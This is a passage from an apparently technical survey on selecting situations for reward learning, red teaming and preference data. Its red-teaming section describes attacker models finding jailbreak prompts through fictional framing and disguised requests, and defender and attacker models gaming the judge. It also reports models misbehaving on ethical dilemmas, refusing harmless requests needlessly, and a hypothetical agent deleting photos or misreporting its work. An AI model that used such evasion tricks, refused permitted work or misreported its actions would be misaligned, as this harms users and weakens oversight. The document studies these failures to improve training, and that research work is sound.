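The difficulty score, by contrast, depends only on the layout. A designer who has fixed the car's behavior in one crowded scene will get another crowded scene next, even if the current reward function already handles it. He and Dragan found that these scenes were repetitive and rarely made the car fail, probably because earlier revisions had dealt with them. Their own method found a failure on a nearly empty road, where the car crashed even though only two other vehicles were in sight.

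They then ran a study with 14 robotics experts from their own institution. Each expert had 10 minutes to get to know the features and then designed reward functions over four rounds with each method. Since nobody knew the experts' true reward functions, He and Dragan counted violations of seven rules, such as colliding, leaving the road, speeding and braking too hard. The information-gain method led to the fewest violations on new scenes. The experts also rated how well the car drove on each proposed scene with their latest reward function. They gave worse ratings on the scenes proposed by the information-gain method than on the hardest-looking scenes.

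Searching for the scenes with the most rule violations can miss failures, though it is simpler and, according to He and Dragan, common in industry. In some of the scenes that experts rated as the clearest edge cases, the car broke none of the seven rules, and in several of these it narrowly missed a collision. Tailgating also breaks none of the rules. A violation count would also treat hard braking as a failure even when it is the right response to an accident ahead. The study's main result depends on the same seven rules, so it can't show how much the method reduced near misses and tailgating.

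Changing the reward function to fix a new edge case may break an earlier scene. He and Dragan's method also lets the designer write a separate reward function for each new scene. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) introduced this approach. Its algorithm treats each function as evidence about the true reward function only in the environment it was written for, and combines the evidence by multiplying the probabilities.

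Ratner and colleagues recruited people online to set reward weights with sliders, either for five environments at once or for one at a time. One main study had 30 people work on grid maps, and the other had 60 work on a robot arm near a person and a vase. In these two studies, setting weights for one environment at a time took 51.4 percent less time on average and gave 69.8 percent less regret in new environments. In three follow-up experiments that varied the number and type of environments, the reductions were 25.7 percent for time and 43.6 percent for regret. The advantage largely disappeared when every map contained all five types of terrain, because each map was then about as hard as the whole set. It also disappeared when each map had only two types, because both methods were then easy.

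The participants could see the path the robot was supposed to take, so the savings apply to expressing a known preference as numbers. A designer who has to decide how a car should behave in an unusual scene may save less.

In the follow-up experiments, people finished faster on maps where many different reward functions would produce the right path, but sets of such maps led to higher regret later. If almost any reward function works on a map, a designer can find one quickly, but the one they find is weak evidence about the true reward function.

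### Inventing behavior for people to label

He and Dragan's algorithm needs a supply of scenes and a reward function with a few known features. ReQueST, which Reddy and colleagues developed two years earlier, instead invents the behavior that people judge, and learns the reward function with neural networks. It first learns from exploratory runs to predict what will happen after each action and which sequences are realistic. It then composes a sequence $\tau$ to solve

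$$\max_{\tau} \; J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau).$$

Here $J(\tau)$ measures how useful the sequence would be as a question, and $p(\tau)$ is its probability under the learned model. The second term penalizes unrealistic sequences, and a larger $\lambda$ increases the penalty. A person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and the reward models train on these labels before the next round.

ReQueST uses four different scores for $J$ and composes a separate sequence for each one. In a car-racing video game, they produced very different behavior:

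| Search aim | Why a label would help | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| high uncertainty | several reward models disagree about the behavior | drove to the edge of the road and slowed down |
| high predicted reward | the reward model may be overrating it | followed the road and took a turn |
| low predicted reward | training data contain few unsafe states | left the road as fast as possible |
| novelty | nothing similar has a label yet | stood still |

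Searching for high predicted reward is the most direct way to find edge cases, because it finds what a system trained on the current reward model would try to do. In Reddy and colleagues' navigation task, the starting data showed neutral positions in the lower left of the map and good ones at the goal, farther up and to the right. The reward model wrongly extrapolated that going still farther in that direction was also good, so its highest-scoring positions were in the upper right corner, well past the goal. The user labeled those positions neutral, which corrected the error before any system had acted on it. The finished reward model recognized all the unsafe states, although ReQueST had never visited one.

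No single aim was best in every task. Leaving out the search for uncertainty hurt most in the navigation task, while leaving out the search for low reward hurt most in the racing game, where unsafe states were otherwise rare. The search for novelty helped at first in a task with handwritten digits, but later slowed learning because its images were repetitive.

The best amount of realism also varied by task. In navigation, where the system would start somewhere new, the realism penalty had to be low. In the racing game, training and deployment were alike, and strictly realistic sequences worked best. When training and test conditions matched in the digit and navigation tasks, ReQueST did no better than methods that asked about real behavior, and sometimes worse.

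The experiments made it easier than usual to invent useful questions. Because the users were simulated, the results don't show how often an invented sequence would confuse a person. In the digit task, the reward learner had to handle digits 0 to 4 after training on 5 to 9, but the image generator had already been trained on all ten. In navigation, the researchers had programmed the rules of movement into the model. A developer who has to train such a model on limited data may end up with one that can't depict the situations that matter.

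*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma et al., 2022) tested ReQueST with real people and first-person video. The agent had to eat three apples in an arena, one of them behind a gate, without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena, and the learned simulator trained on their recordings. One contractor then spent 10 hours judging simulated clips by drawing a curve that rose when the agent was doing well and fell when it was near danger. The first 500 clips showed random behavior. The other 200 showed behavior the current reward model scored very high or very low, so this version used only two of the four search aims.

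The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average, compared with one for an agent that moved at random. A standard reinforcement learning agent ate all three but fell off at least 900 times while learning. ReQueST reduced unsafe events during training by a factor of 3 to 20, and all the remaining events were mistakes the contractors made while exploring.

An agent trained on good, unsafe and neutral labels instead of curves ate barely one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed the agent eating, so the labels contained almost no examples of success. But the clips contained many approaches to apples, and the curves gave information about every one. The richer query therefore made up for a poor choice of situations.

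The main comparisons don't isolate how much the 200 targeted clips contributed. The curves scored closeness to an apple, which would have taught the agent to stand beside one forever, so the researchers added a hand-written bonus for eating it. Rahtz and colleagues also point out that the approach relies on people recognizing danger and works better if there are warning signs. A robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor gives little warning, because it goes from safe to unsafe almost instantly.

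### Searching for failures in language models

In red teaming, testers look for prompts that make a language model misbehave. The developer can then train the model on the prompts the testers find, so the search determines which failures get corrected.

According to *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), safety training typically relies on fixed sets of prompts, some from human testers and some from known techniques. A model can learn to resist all of these prompts and still fail when a tester adapts. Human testers are good at adapting and at noticing harms that nobody has listed, but they are slow. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) cites a review of red teaming on more than 100 AI products that describes human judgment as essential.

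In automated search, one language model, the attacker, tests another, the defender. Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker receives a harmful goal from a public list and writes either a single prompt or a series that adapts to the defender's replies. A judge model, GPT-4.1, then scores how far the defender's response serves the goal and whether the attacker's prompts were coherent and relevant. The attacker trains to increase these scores, then stays fixed while the defender trains on a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, and the cycle repeats.

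This search tends to find the same failure over and over. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw the variety of prompts collapse during training, and two recent techniques for preventing this did not solve the problem.

Tava reproduced the effect with a simpler reward of 1 for a successful prompt and 0 for any other. For each goal, the attacker writes 16 prompts, and the algorithm compares the reward $r_i$ of each one with the average for the group, $\bar r$, in units of the standard deviation $\sigma_r$:

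$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Training makes prompts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If 4 of the 16 prompts succeed, each success scores about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. A success scores the same whether it reveals a new weakness or is another variation on an old one, so the reward does not push the attacker to find new weaknesses.

Tava measured variety by converting the prompts into lists of numbers and averaging the distances between prompts for the same goal. In each of three runs, variety fell by 37 to 39 percent over 24 rounds of attacker training. Part of this drop occurred because the prompts got longer, and the measure rates longer prompts as more alike. Among prompts of similar length, variety fell by 28 to 32 percent. Over the same 24 rounds, the share of goals for which the first prompt succeeded against the original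 defender rose from at most 4 percent to between 58 and 85 percent.

The share of successful prompts that presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical also rose, from 14 percent early in training to 63 percent by the end. But the prompts' variety had risen at first in two of the three runs, so a developer could keep successful prompts from early in the search as well as from the end.

A more successful attacker can also produce more varied prompts. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), the more successful trained models tended to have more varied successful prompts, although the untrained attacker's were slightly more varied than those of the best trained models. Comparing one attacker before and after training may therefore show a different pattern from comparing several trained attackers.

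Some methods reward variety directly. Tava mentions one that adds a novelty bonus, one that rewards prompts that differ from past attempts, and Rainbow Teaming, which uses quality-diversity search. Such a search typically sorts results by features such as topic and style and keeps the best in each category, much as a developer might fill a coverage table for a candidate pool.

*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports that retraining the defender only delays the narrowing, even though it should force the attacker to move on from prompts that no longer work. By the 24th round, attackers had lost about as much variety against a retrained defender as against a fixed one. Retraining also didn't stop the attacks in Tava's experiment, where the attacker's typical success rate against the current, retrained defender rose from about 4 percent in the first three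 rounds to about 40 percent in the last three. Bullwinkel and colleagues had better results with their more detailed rewards, and report that their retrained defenders were competitive on safety and still generally useful.

In both experiments, a model decided what counted as a failure. That makes it possible to check tens of thousands of prompts, but the attacker and the defender can both exploit the judge. Bullwinkel and colleagues had to add fixed checks to stop the defender from evading the judge by switching to another script, and the attacker from earning credit by answering the harmful request itself. Human labelers would probably notice such tricks immediately. They could also say that a response was harmless after all, or that a refusal was right but unhelpfully worded, which a score for attack success doesn't capture.

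People can't label everything an automated search produces, though. Each of Tava's runs generated 36,864 prompts during training, which would take a person more than 600 hours to label at one minute each. If a developer sent people a random 100 of the successful prompts from the end of training, about 63 would be fictional or hypothetical requests, and probably none would disguise the request through misspelling or coding. Taking a fixed number from each type would be better. But only about 6 of these 5,616 successful prompts disguised the request, so the developer may need to direct the search toward rare types or have human testers write them.

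### Overfitting and needless refusal

A system trained on its known failures may learn to avoid only those. Kutasov and colleagues' work on Claude, described earlier, gives the clearest evidence. On average, the model misbehaved in 22 percent of runs on a set of fictional dilemmas. The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI resisted temptation, but the rate fell only to 15 percent.

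They then kept the same type of dilemma but improved the responses, so that the AI explained its values instead of merely behaving well. This reduced the rate to about 3 percent, so the first attempt's weak result was partly due to the responses, not only to the choice of situations.

The choice of situations still mattered. Training on a different dataset, in which the user faced the ethical dilemma and the AI only gave advice, matched the improvement from the dilemma training with 28 times less data and led to better behavior on a broader automated assessment. Kutasov and colleagues still think it makes sense to train directly on a narrow problem, such as one particular way around a model's safeguards. But they saw the failures in the dilemmas as a sign of a broader problem, and training on those dilemmas risked hiding the failures without fixing that problem. A developer who finds a failure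 like this can keep the situation as a test, work out what caused the failure, and train on different situations that involve the same cause.

He and Dragan's results are more favorable to failure search, because the scenes it found improved driving in scenes the designer hadn't seen. In their task, each answer changes the belief about six weights that apply on every road. A language model has no such short list of weights, so correcting it in one situation may not change its behavior in others. Their search also didn't start from known failures, which makes it less likely to keep returning to the same one.

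Searching for harmful answers also risks teaching the model to refuse too much. If every training example is a request the model should have refused, then refusing everything fits the data perfectly. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore mix in harmless requests and reward the defender for answering them helpfully. Tava's defender also trained on a mix, with up to 64 successful attacks and 32 harmless requests per round. Across three runs, the number of refusals on 56 harmless test prompts rose by two, one and zero.

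An increase of two needless refusals in 56 prompts, or 3.6 percentage points, could affect many requests because harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful, and training reduces the share of those the model answers from 10 percent to 1 percent. Among a million requests, this would prevent 90 harmful answers, but a 3.6-point increase would add about 36,000 needless refusals. Whether this is worth it depends on how bad the harmful answers are. However, 56 prompts are too few to tell whether the true increase is 3.6 points or close to zero.

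Tava's harmless prompts were also ordinary instructions, but a model is most likely to refuse needlessly when a harmless request resembles a harmful one. Bullwinkel and colleagues include such requests in their tests, which gives a better idea of how often a model refuses harmless requests.

A developer can also search for the opposite failure, a needless refusal. Similarly, ReQueST searches for behavior with high or low predicted reward, which the reward model may have overrated or underrated. Either search produces a sample full of unusual cases, so the developer may have to reweight it before using it to estimate how often the system fails.

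## Choosing prompts for language-model preference data

For a language model, the situation is usually a prompt, and the query usually asks someone to compare two responses to it. A developer who can pay for 10,000 comparisons has to decide which prompts to use, which responses to compare, and how many comparisons to collect for each prompt. The same budget covers 10,000 prompts with one comparison each or 1,000 prompts with ten each. Papers often call all three decisions "data selection", so readers can easily mistake a result about one for advice about another.

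The choice of prompts and the choice of responses also affect each other. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two prompts. "Are you an AI assistant?" gets much the same answer every time, so no choice of responses will make the comparison informative. A question about how to hack a computer can get anything from instructions to a refusal, but a careless choice of responses may still pair two refusals.

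### More prompts or more responses

In late 2024, Hou, Du and colleagues tested breadth directly in *Does RLHF Scale?*, training reward models on about 11,000 mathematics questions. In one series, they kept all the questions and varied the number of solutions to each from 5 to 40. In the other, they kept 40 solutions per question and varied the number of questions, starting from an eighth of them. Some training sets in the two series are the same size. For example, 11,000 questions with 5 solutions each and 1,375 questions with 40 each both come to 55,000 solutions.

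Each reward model then picked the best of 4 or 64 solutions that a language model had written to each test problem. For the same amount of data, training on more questions consistently worked better than training on more solutions per question, and the advantage was larger when the reward model had 64 solutions to choose from. The span test for the delivery robot would lead us to expect this, because forty solutions to one geometry problem can go wrong in many ways, but only in the ways that problem allows.

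The pattern was different for policy training, where extra responses require no human effort because the reward model scores them. Most of the benefit came from increasing the number of responses per prompt from one to four, and results on a test of general chat got significantly worse at 16. Adding prompts also soon stopped helping, although Hou and colleagues had more than 200,000. They recommend using as many varied prompts as possible for the reward model, but a moderate number of good ones for the policy.

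The labels in the breadth test recorded whether a solution was correct, so the result may not hold for preferences about tone, caution or helpfulness. Later work on general prompts fits part of the pattern. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) collected one comparison per prompt, so more data always meant more prompts. With its best methods, fine-tuned language models needed only 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons to beat models trained on 60,000 less carefully chosen ones. Reward models needed about 40,000 to match a full dataset collected without active selection. This suggests that outside mathematics, too, reward models keep benefiting from additional prompts for longer than fine-tuned language models do. But the study didn't compare using more prompts with collecting more responses per prompt for a fixed amount of data, so its results don't confirm the 2024 finding.

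### Scoring a prompt before anyone answers

One way to score a prompt is to train several reward models and measure how much they disagree about its responses. If one model predicts that the first of two responses is 2 points better than the second, and another predicts that it is 2 points worse, a person's answer will contradict at least one of them. To save computing, Melikidze and colleagues train several small networks on top of one shared language model and use the standard deviation of their predictions as the score. This score can be low even when the models are wrong, because models trained on the same data can make the same mistake.

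Guo and colleagues score a prompt by its preference variance. They generate $n$ responses, use a reward model to predict the probability $p_{ij}$ that response $i$ would beat response $j$, and calculate

$$\mathrm{PVar}(x) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \ne j} \left(p_{ij} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2.$$

The score is 0 if every pair is a toss-up and 0.25 if every pair has a certain winner. Here are three made-up prompts with three responses each:

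| Prompt | Predicted rewards | Largest gap | Preference variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 0, −2 | 4 | 0.174 |
| B | 2, 2, −2 | 4 | 0.155 |
| C | 0.2, 0, −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.005 |

For prompt A, the better responses in the three pairs have predicted chances of winning of 0.881, 0.881 and 0.982. Their squared distances from one half are 0.145, 0.145 and 0.232, which average 0.174. A simpler rule that uses only the largest gap would rank A and B equally.

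The argument for this score concerns direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Guo and colleagues prove that the size of the update a prompt can cause is at most a constant times the cube root of its preference variance. This is only an upper limit, so a prompt with a high score may still cause a small update. If the constant is the same for A and C, A's limit is only about 3.3 times C's, even though its score is 35 times as high.

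Preference variance is high for prompts where the reward model already predicts clear winners, so despite its name, it doesn't measure uncertainty about what people want. A label on such a prompt may help train the policy, but if the prediction was right, the developer learns little from it about people's preferences.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, take their score from experimental design, the branch of statistics that deals with which measurements to make. They describe each response by a list of features taken from the last layer of the reward model. The score of a set of comparisons $C$ is

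$$\det \sum_{i \in C} p_i(1-p_i)\, d_i d_i^{\top},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference in features between the two responses and $p_i$ is the predicted chance that the first one wins. Statisticians call a set that maximizes this determinant D-optimal.

Suppose there are two features, length and accuracy, and the reward model currently gives length a weight of 0 and accuracy a weight of 1. The developer can afford two comparisons:

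| First comparison | Second comparison | Score |
|---|---|---|
| length differs by 2 | length differs by 2 | 0 |
| length differs by 2 | accuracy differs by 2 | 0.42 |
| length differs by 2 | accuracy differs by 6 | 0.09 |

The first set scores zero because it contains no information about accuracy, the same kind of gap that the span test finds. The last set scores low because the more accurate response is almost certain to win. Shen and colleagues compare this to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, from which we learn little about how good either player is. But the most informative comparison is usually not the closest one either. With only one feature, the score is highest at a reward gap of about 2.4, where the better response wins 92 percent of the time.

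In their experiments, each round began with 500 prompts drawn at random, and the rule then picked from the possible comparisons. Across three language models and two datasets, D-optimal selection and a variant that accounts for earlier answers gave better and more stable results than the other rules. Smaller batches with frequent retraining also helped. But the score is calculated as if the reward model were a weighted sum of fixed features, and Liu and colleagues note that nobody has fully studied how good such approximations are for deep networks.

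Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, start with two fixed responses to each prompt, so choosing a comparison means choosing a prompt. Their method predicts the reward gap between the two responses, with a margin of error, and asks how far the margin would have to shrink before the winner is clear. The score is the margin of error minus the size of the predicted gap:

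| Prompt | Predicted gap | Margin of error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 3.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| E | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| F | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

A rule based only on the margin of error would pick D, although the first response is already the clear winner there. A rule based on preference variance would also pick D, because D's predicted gap is large. Choosing the smallest predicted gap would pick F. Zhao and Jun's rule picks E, where the winner is most uncertain.

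They prove that the difference can be large. Suppose there are $d$ unrelated comparisons, all easy except one with a gap of $\epsilon$. A rule based only on the margin of error needs a number of answers proportional to $d/\epsilon^2$, while theirs needs $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With $d = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the first rule needs 10,000 answers and theirs needs 200.

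On a public dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, Zhao and Jun's rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than the five alternatives they tested, including random choice. D-optimal selection did well early but then improved little. Choosing the comparisons closest to a tie started slowly but caught up. In a second test, reward models picked the best of eight new responses to each prompt. The results favored their rule at all three budgets, but some of the differences could be due to chance.

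*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2026) chooses prompts and responses together. It calculates how each comparison would change the language model being trained and favors those that would change it differently from the comparisons already selected. The selection depends on the model, so two developers with the same prompts may need labels for different comparisons. In each round, the latest model writes new responses, which keeps the comparisons close to its current behavior.

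### Comparing responses to different prompts

A developer could also show people two different prompts, each with a response, and ask which response is better. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that the usual comparison model doesn't require the two responses to share a prompt. They prove that mixing prompts should make labels more accurate on average if response quality has a similar, symmetric spread for every prompt and people make fewer mistakes when the gap in quality is larger.

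Suppose the reward gap between two responses to the same prompt follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1. Under the comparison model, people would pick the better response about 67 percent of the time. If average quality varies as much between prompts as quality does between responses to a single prompt, comparing responses to different prompts doubles the variance of the gap and raises accuracy to about 73 percent.

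Mixing also gives a selection rule far more pairs to choose from. With 500 prompts and ten responses to each, there are 22,500 pairs that share a prompt and millions that don't. Shen and colleagues found that mixed comparisons made learning more efficient in most cases, especially for a rule that picks the most closely matched pairs.

Some of the extra information is of little use, though. If every comparison is between responses to the same prompt, adding any constant to the reward model's scores for all responses to that prompt doesn't affect the fit. This ambiguity is harmless because the policy never has to choose which prompt to answer. Part of the information in each answer to a mixed comparison goes toward resolving it.

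It is also unclear how well people can make these comparisons, such as deciding whether a correct answer about taxes is better than a mediocre poem. Shen and colleagues' experiments used labels from a reward model, which scores every response on the same scale by design.

### When active selection loses to random choice

ActiveUltraFeedback uses every prompt in the collection and chooses which responses to label. Its developers leave prompt selection to future work. For each prompt, 30 open-weight language models write responses, and an ensemble of reward models predicts how good each response is and how uncertain that prediction is. A selection rule picks two responses, an AI judge labels them, and the ensemble trains on the new labels before the next batch.

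The table gives the improvement over the starting model on two measures. The first is a DPO fine-tuned model's average score on four tests, which cover mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general chat. The second is the accuracy of a reward model trained on the same data.

| Responses compared | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| two at random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| the most uncertain pair (InfoMax) | 0.016 | 0.297 |
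| two that may each be the best (DTS) | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| a likely best one and its closest rival (MaxMinLCB) | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| a likely best one and a likely worst one (DRTS) | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| the largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| a large and a small model from one family (DeltaQwen) | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 for fine-tuned models and 0.02 for reward models as noise. By that standard, none of the three existing active methods (InfoMax, DTS and MaxMinLCB) beat random choice on either measure, and all three were worse for fine-tuning. DTS and MaxMinLCB did find good responses, but they paired them with each other, and DPO learns little from such pairs. A rule that finds the best response efficiently can therefore be a poor way to collect training data.

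Melikidze and colleagues introduced DRTS and DeltaUCB, the methods claimed to match or beat earlier ones with one-sixth of the data. The claim holds for fine-tuning, where up to 10,000 comparisons did better than 60,000 random ones, but for reward models the saving was about a third. The claim also counts only labels. The system generates 300,000 responses to produce 10,000 comparisons, so it saves money only if labels cost much more than computing. DeltaQwen, which needs no labels because it assumes that the larger model's response is better, gave slightly better results with DPO. But it did much worse with two other training methods and was far behind random choice for reward models.

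The advantage over random choice also depends on the training method and the budget. Random pairs did much better with those two other methods than with DPO, but only when there were many pairs.

The gains over random choice are smaller for prompts. Guo and colleagues compared models trained on the half of the prompts with the highest preference variance with models trained on a random half. On a chat benchmark that adjusts for response length, the models trained on the selected half had win rates 0.2 to 3.4 percentage points higher across two models and two datasets. Without that adjustment, one of the four comparisons was a tie. A random half already contains about half of the high-variance prompts, which limits how much selection can gain.

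A stricter selection, using only the top tenth of the prompts, gave a win rate of 34.3 percent, compared with 32.5 percent for the full dataset. The comparison doesn't include a random tenth of the prompts, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the choice of prompts and how much from training on less data.

Lin and colleagues also criticize simple selection rules for not working reliably across tasks and models. It makes sense to set aside part of the budget for random prompts and check whether the chosen rule beats them on the model in question.

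### Machine labels and familiar prompts

Most of these experiments had no people in them:

| Study | Source of the labels | Test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues (breadth test) | correctness of the solution | similar mathematics problems |
| Guo and colleagues | a reward model or an AI judge | public chat benchmarks |
| Shen and colleagues | a reward model | from the same datasets |
| Melikidze and colleagues | an AI judge | public benchmarks |
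| Zhao and Jun | people | from the same dataset |

In Guo and colleagues' main experiments, the same reward model scored the prompts and chose the winning responses. The results therefore show how efficiently a language model can learn that reward model's preferences. The labels in their top-tenth experiment came from the UltraFeedback dataset. Guo and colleagues describe these labels as human, but Melikidze and colleagues say an AI judge labeled the dataset.

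An AI judge makes large experiments affordable, but it represents a single point of view. If people are evenly split over two responses because their values conflict, the average reward gap is zero. Zhao and Jun's theory excludes this case by assuming that every comparison has a true winner. In practice, their rule could keep choosing such questions, because more answers would never reveal a winner.

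If the test prompts resemble the training prompts, a selection rule that concentrates on common topics can do well on the test and still leave the reward model wrong about rare ones. Only a test on different kinds of prompts would reveal those errors.

### When the prompt starts a long task

Liu and colleagues note that many RLHF methods treat prompts as independent. That is reasonable for a chatbot that gives a single reply, but an agent that works for 50 steps creates new situations through its own actions, and the prompt is only the first. Suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space. The request looks routine, and several reward models might agree about the first few actions. At step 30, the agent finds a folder of family photos with no backup. A score based on the prompt and the first response would not single out this task.

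The developer therefore has to choose a step as well as a task. A thousand tasks of 50 steps each contain 50,000 candidate situations. A single preference between two complete runs doesn't show how bad the person thinks each mistake is. For example, one run might delete the photos, while the other keeps them but misreports how much space is free.

It may be better to restart the agent from step 30, generate two continuations and have people compare them. The history up to that step then serves as the prompt, so the same scoring rules could apply. People still have to read enough of the history to judge the continuations, so each comparison takes longer.

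Software could help choose which steps to show people. Hou and colleagues labeled steps in mathematical solutions by running the model several times from each one and recording how often it reached the correct answer. A developer could send people the steps where this success rate suddenly changes. But this works only if software can check the outcome, and a check for free disk space would count deleting the photos as a success. The step labels improved reward models for mathematics, but gave mixed results on science questions and coding.

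Long tasks make some of the 2026 methods harder to use. If ActiveUltraFeedback generated 30 complete runs of 50 steps, it would need 1,500 model outputs for one comparison. Melikidze and colleagues already consider the computation substantial for single replies, and suggest choosing which models to query before generating anything. Longer texts tend to produce smaller gradients, which would make ActiveDPO's score favor short ones, so Lin and colleagues scale all gradients to the same size. This correction would matter more for agents, whose transcripts can run from a few lines to hundreds of pages.

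Kutasov and colleagues' experiment with tool definitions suggests that a broad set of tasks for agents should vary the available tools, the agent's permissions and whether it can undo its actions, as well as the topic. The experiments by Guo, Shen, Melikidze, and Zhao and Jun all tested single replies, so they don't show which score would lead a developer to step 30 of a long task. Anyone who tries one of these scores on long tasks should compare the steps it selects with steps picked at random.

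## Choosing cases in which values conflict

Suppose a user has written a poem for a friend's funeral and asks a chatbot whether it is any good. The poem is clumsy, so a fully honest answer would hurt and a purely kind one would mislead. A developer wants to learn how much weight people give to honesty, $w_h$, compared with kindness, $w_k$. Here are three made-up choices, with each response scored out of 5 on both values:

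| Case | First response | Second response | The first is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | honesty 5, kindness 5 | honesty 2, kindness 3 | always |
| B | honesty 5, kindness 2 | honesty 3, kindness 3 | $w_h/w_k > 0.5$ |
| C | honesty 4, kindness 1 | honesty 3, kindness 4 | $w_h/w_k > 3$ |

Anyone who cares about both values prefers the first response in case A, so we can't learn anything about the ratio of the weights from their answers. If people's ratios range from 1 to 6, they all agree in case B too. Their agreement rules out ratios below 0.5, but it doesn't narrow the range from 1 to 6. People disagree in case C, and the share who choose the first response is the share whose ratio is above 3.

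Developers face the same problem when they write a model specification, a statement of how their AI should behave. OpenAI's specification illustrates its principles with sample prompts and responses, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that these are often hard prompts near an important decision boundary. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a review of the 2025 version, objects that the right answer in many of the examples was overdetermined. Such examples resemble case A and don't show readers where the line should be.

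### Using disagreement between models

An easy way to look for contested cases is to send the same request to many language models and see where their answers differ. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They began with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, which form about 5.5 million possible pairs. They drew 150,000 pairs at random and, for each pair, had language models write a user request that made it hard to satisfy both values. The models also wrote two variants of each request in which the user already leaned toward one of the values. This produced more than 410,000 requests, of which about 300,000 were distinct enough to bring out different behavior.

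In one case, a manager wants a paragraph for the board stating, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by half. In another, a user asks whether an internet company should charge low-income rural communities less than wealthy cities. Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for the lower price, while GPT-4.1 emphasized profitability.

Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. For each of the two values behind a request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favors it) and placed every response on it. If $r_i^v$ is the score of model $i$ on value $v$, the disagreement on request $x$ is the larger of the two standard deviations:

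$$D(x) = \max_{v \in \{v_1, v_2\}} \mathrm{SD}\left(r_1^v, \ldots, r_{12}^v\right)$$

Zhang and colleagues counted a disagreement score of 1.5 or more as high. If six models score 1 and six score 5, the disagreement score is 2. A single dissenting model usually isn't enough to reach 1.5. Eleven scores of 5 and one of 0 give about 1.4, although eleven scores of 6 and one of 0 give about 1.7. On more than 220,000 requests, at least one pair of models differed significantly, and on over 70,000 the split was much wider.

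To see whether disagreement points to gaps in a specification, the researchers checked five OpenAI models against the company's specification, which was the only detailed one public at the time. Three judge models read the specification and voted on each response. A response failed if most judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| 1,000 requests drawn from | All five models pass | All five models fail |
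|---|---|---|
| the whole set | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| those that divided all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| those that divided the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

If five different answers all fail, there may be no answer that could have passed. Zhang and colleagues found such cases among requests for risky information that might have a legitimate research use. Complying breaks a safety restriction, while refusing breaks the principle "assume best intentions". All five models failed together 4.6 times as often on requests that divided them as on random ones. They all failed on 9.7 percent of the requests with the most disagreement, compared with 0.7 percent of those with the least. The paper's headline figure of 5 to 13 times comes from these comparisons. Even on the most divisive requests, though, at least one model gave an acceptable answer more than 90 percent of the time.

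Disagreement can also come from mistakes, which public consultation could not help with. Some models refused to write ordinary code in the programming language Rust because it used a feature called "unsafe". In other cases, a safety filter blocked a study plan for synthetic biology. A developer can fix such mistakes without asking anyone which value should prevail.

The method also misses conflicts that every model resolves the same way. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although their specification includes an instruction to present views from any point on a spectrum of opinion. Zhang and colleagues compare this with an example in the specification where the model should write a business plan for a tobacco company without moralizing. The comparison is loose, because a business plan need not contain falsehoods. Still, people could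 reasonably disagree about whether a model should write the essay, and choosing only cases where models disagree would leave it out.

### Do models disagree where people do?

Models both wrote and graded the answers in this study. The three judges agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. One request was to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in modern slang and emojis, and the model refused. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged that a conscientious employee may push back in this way, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged that the user was entitled to have their own material rewritten.

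Human graders might not have agreed any better. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), people rated the logical quality of responses about value trade-offs. Agreement between two people was 0.101 on a scale similar to kappa, compared with 0.212 between a person and a model judge. But the raters were told to ignore which value a response favored. A model may be good at judging logic and still be bad at predicting which value people would choose.

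The evidence on this is discouraging. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compares the judgments of people and models on moral dilemmas. Their judgments matched well where nearly all people agreed. Where people were almost evenly split, the proportions giving each verdict differed by about 0.34 for GPT-based models, which often settled on one verdict, usually that the behavior was acceptable. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) finds a similar pattern in international surveys. Homosexuality was among the topics on which countries differed most, but two models placed it among those with the most agreement.

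The disagreement score is zero when twelve models all call something acceptable, even if half the public disagrees. A developer who relies on the score should also show people a random sample of requests on which the models agreed. If people disagree about many of these, the score is missing contested cases.

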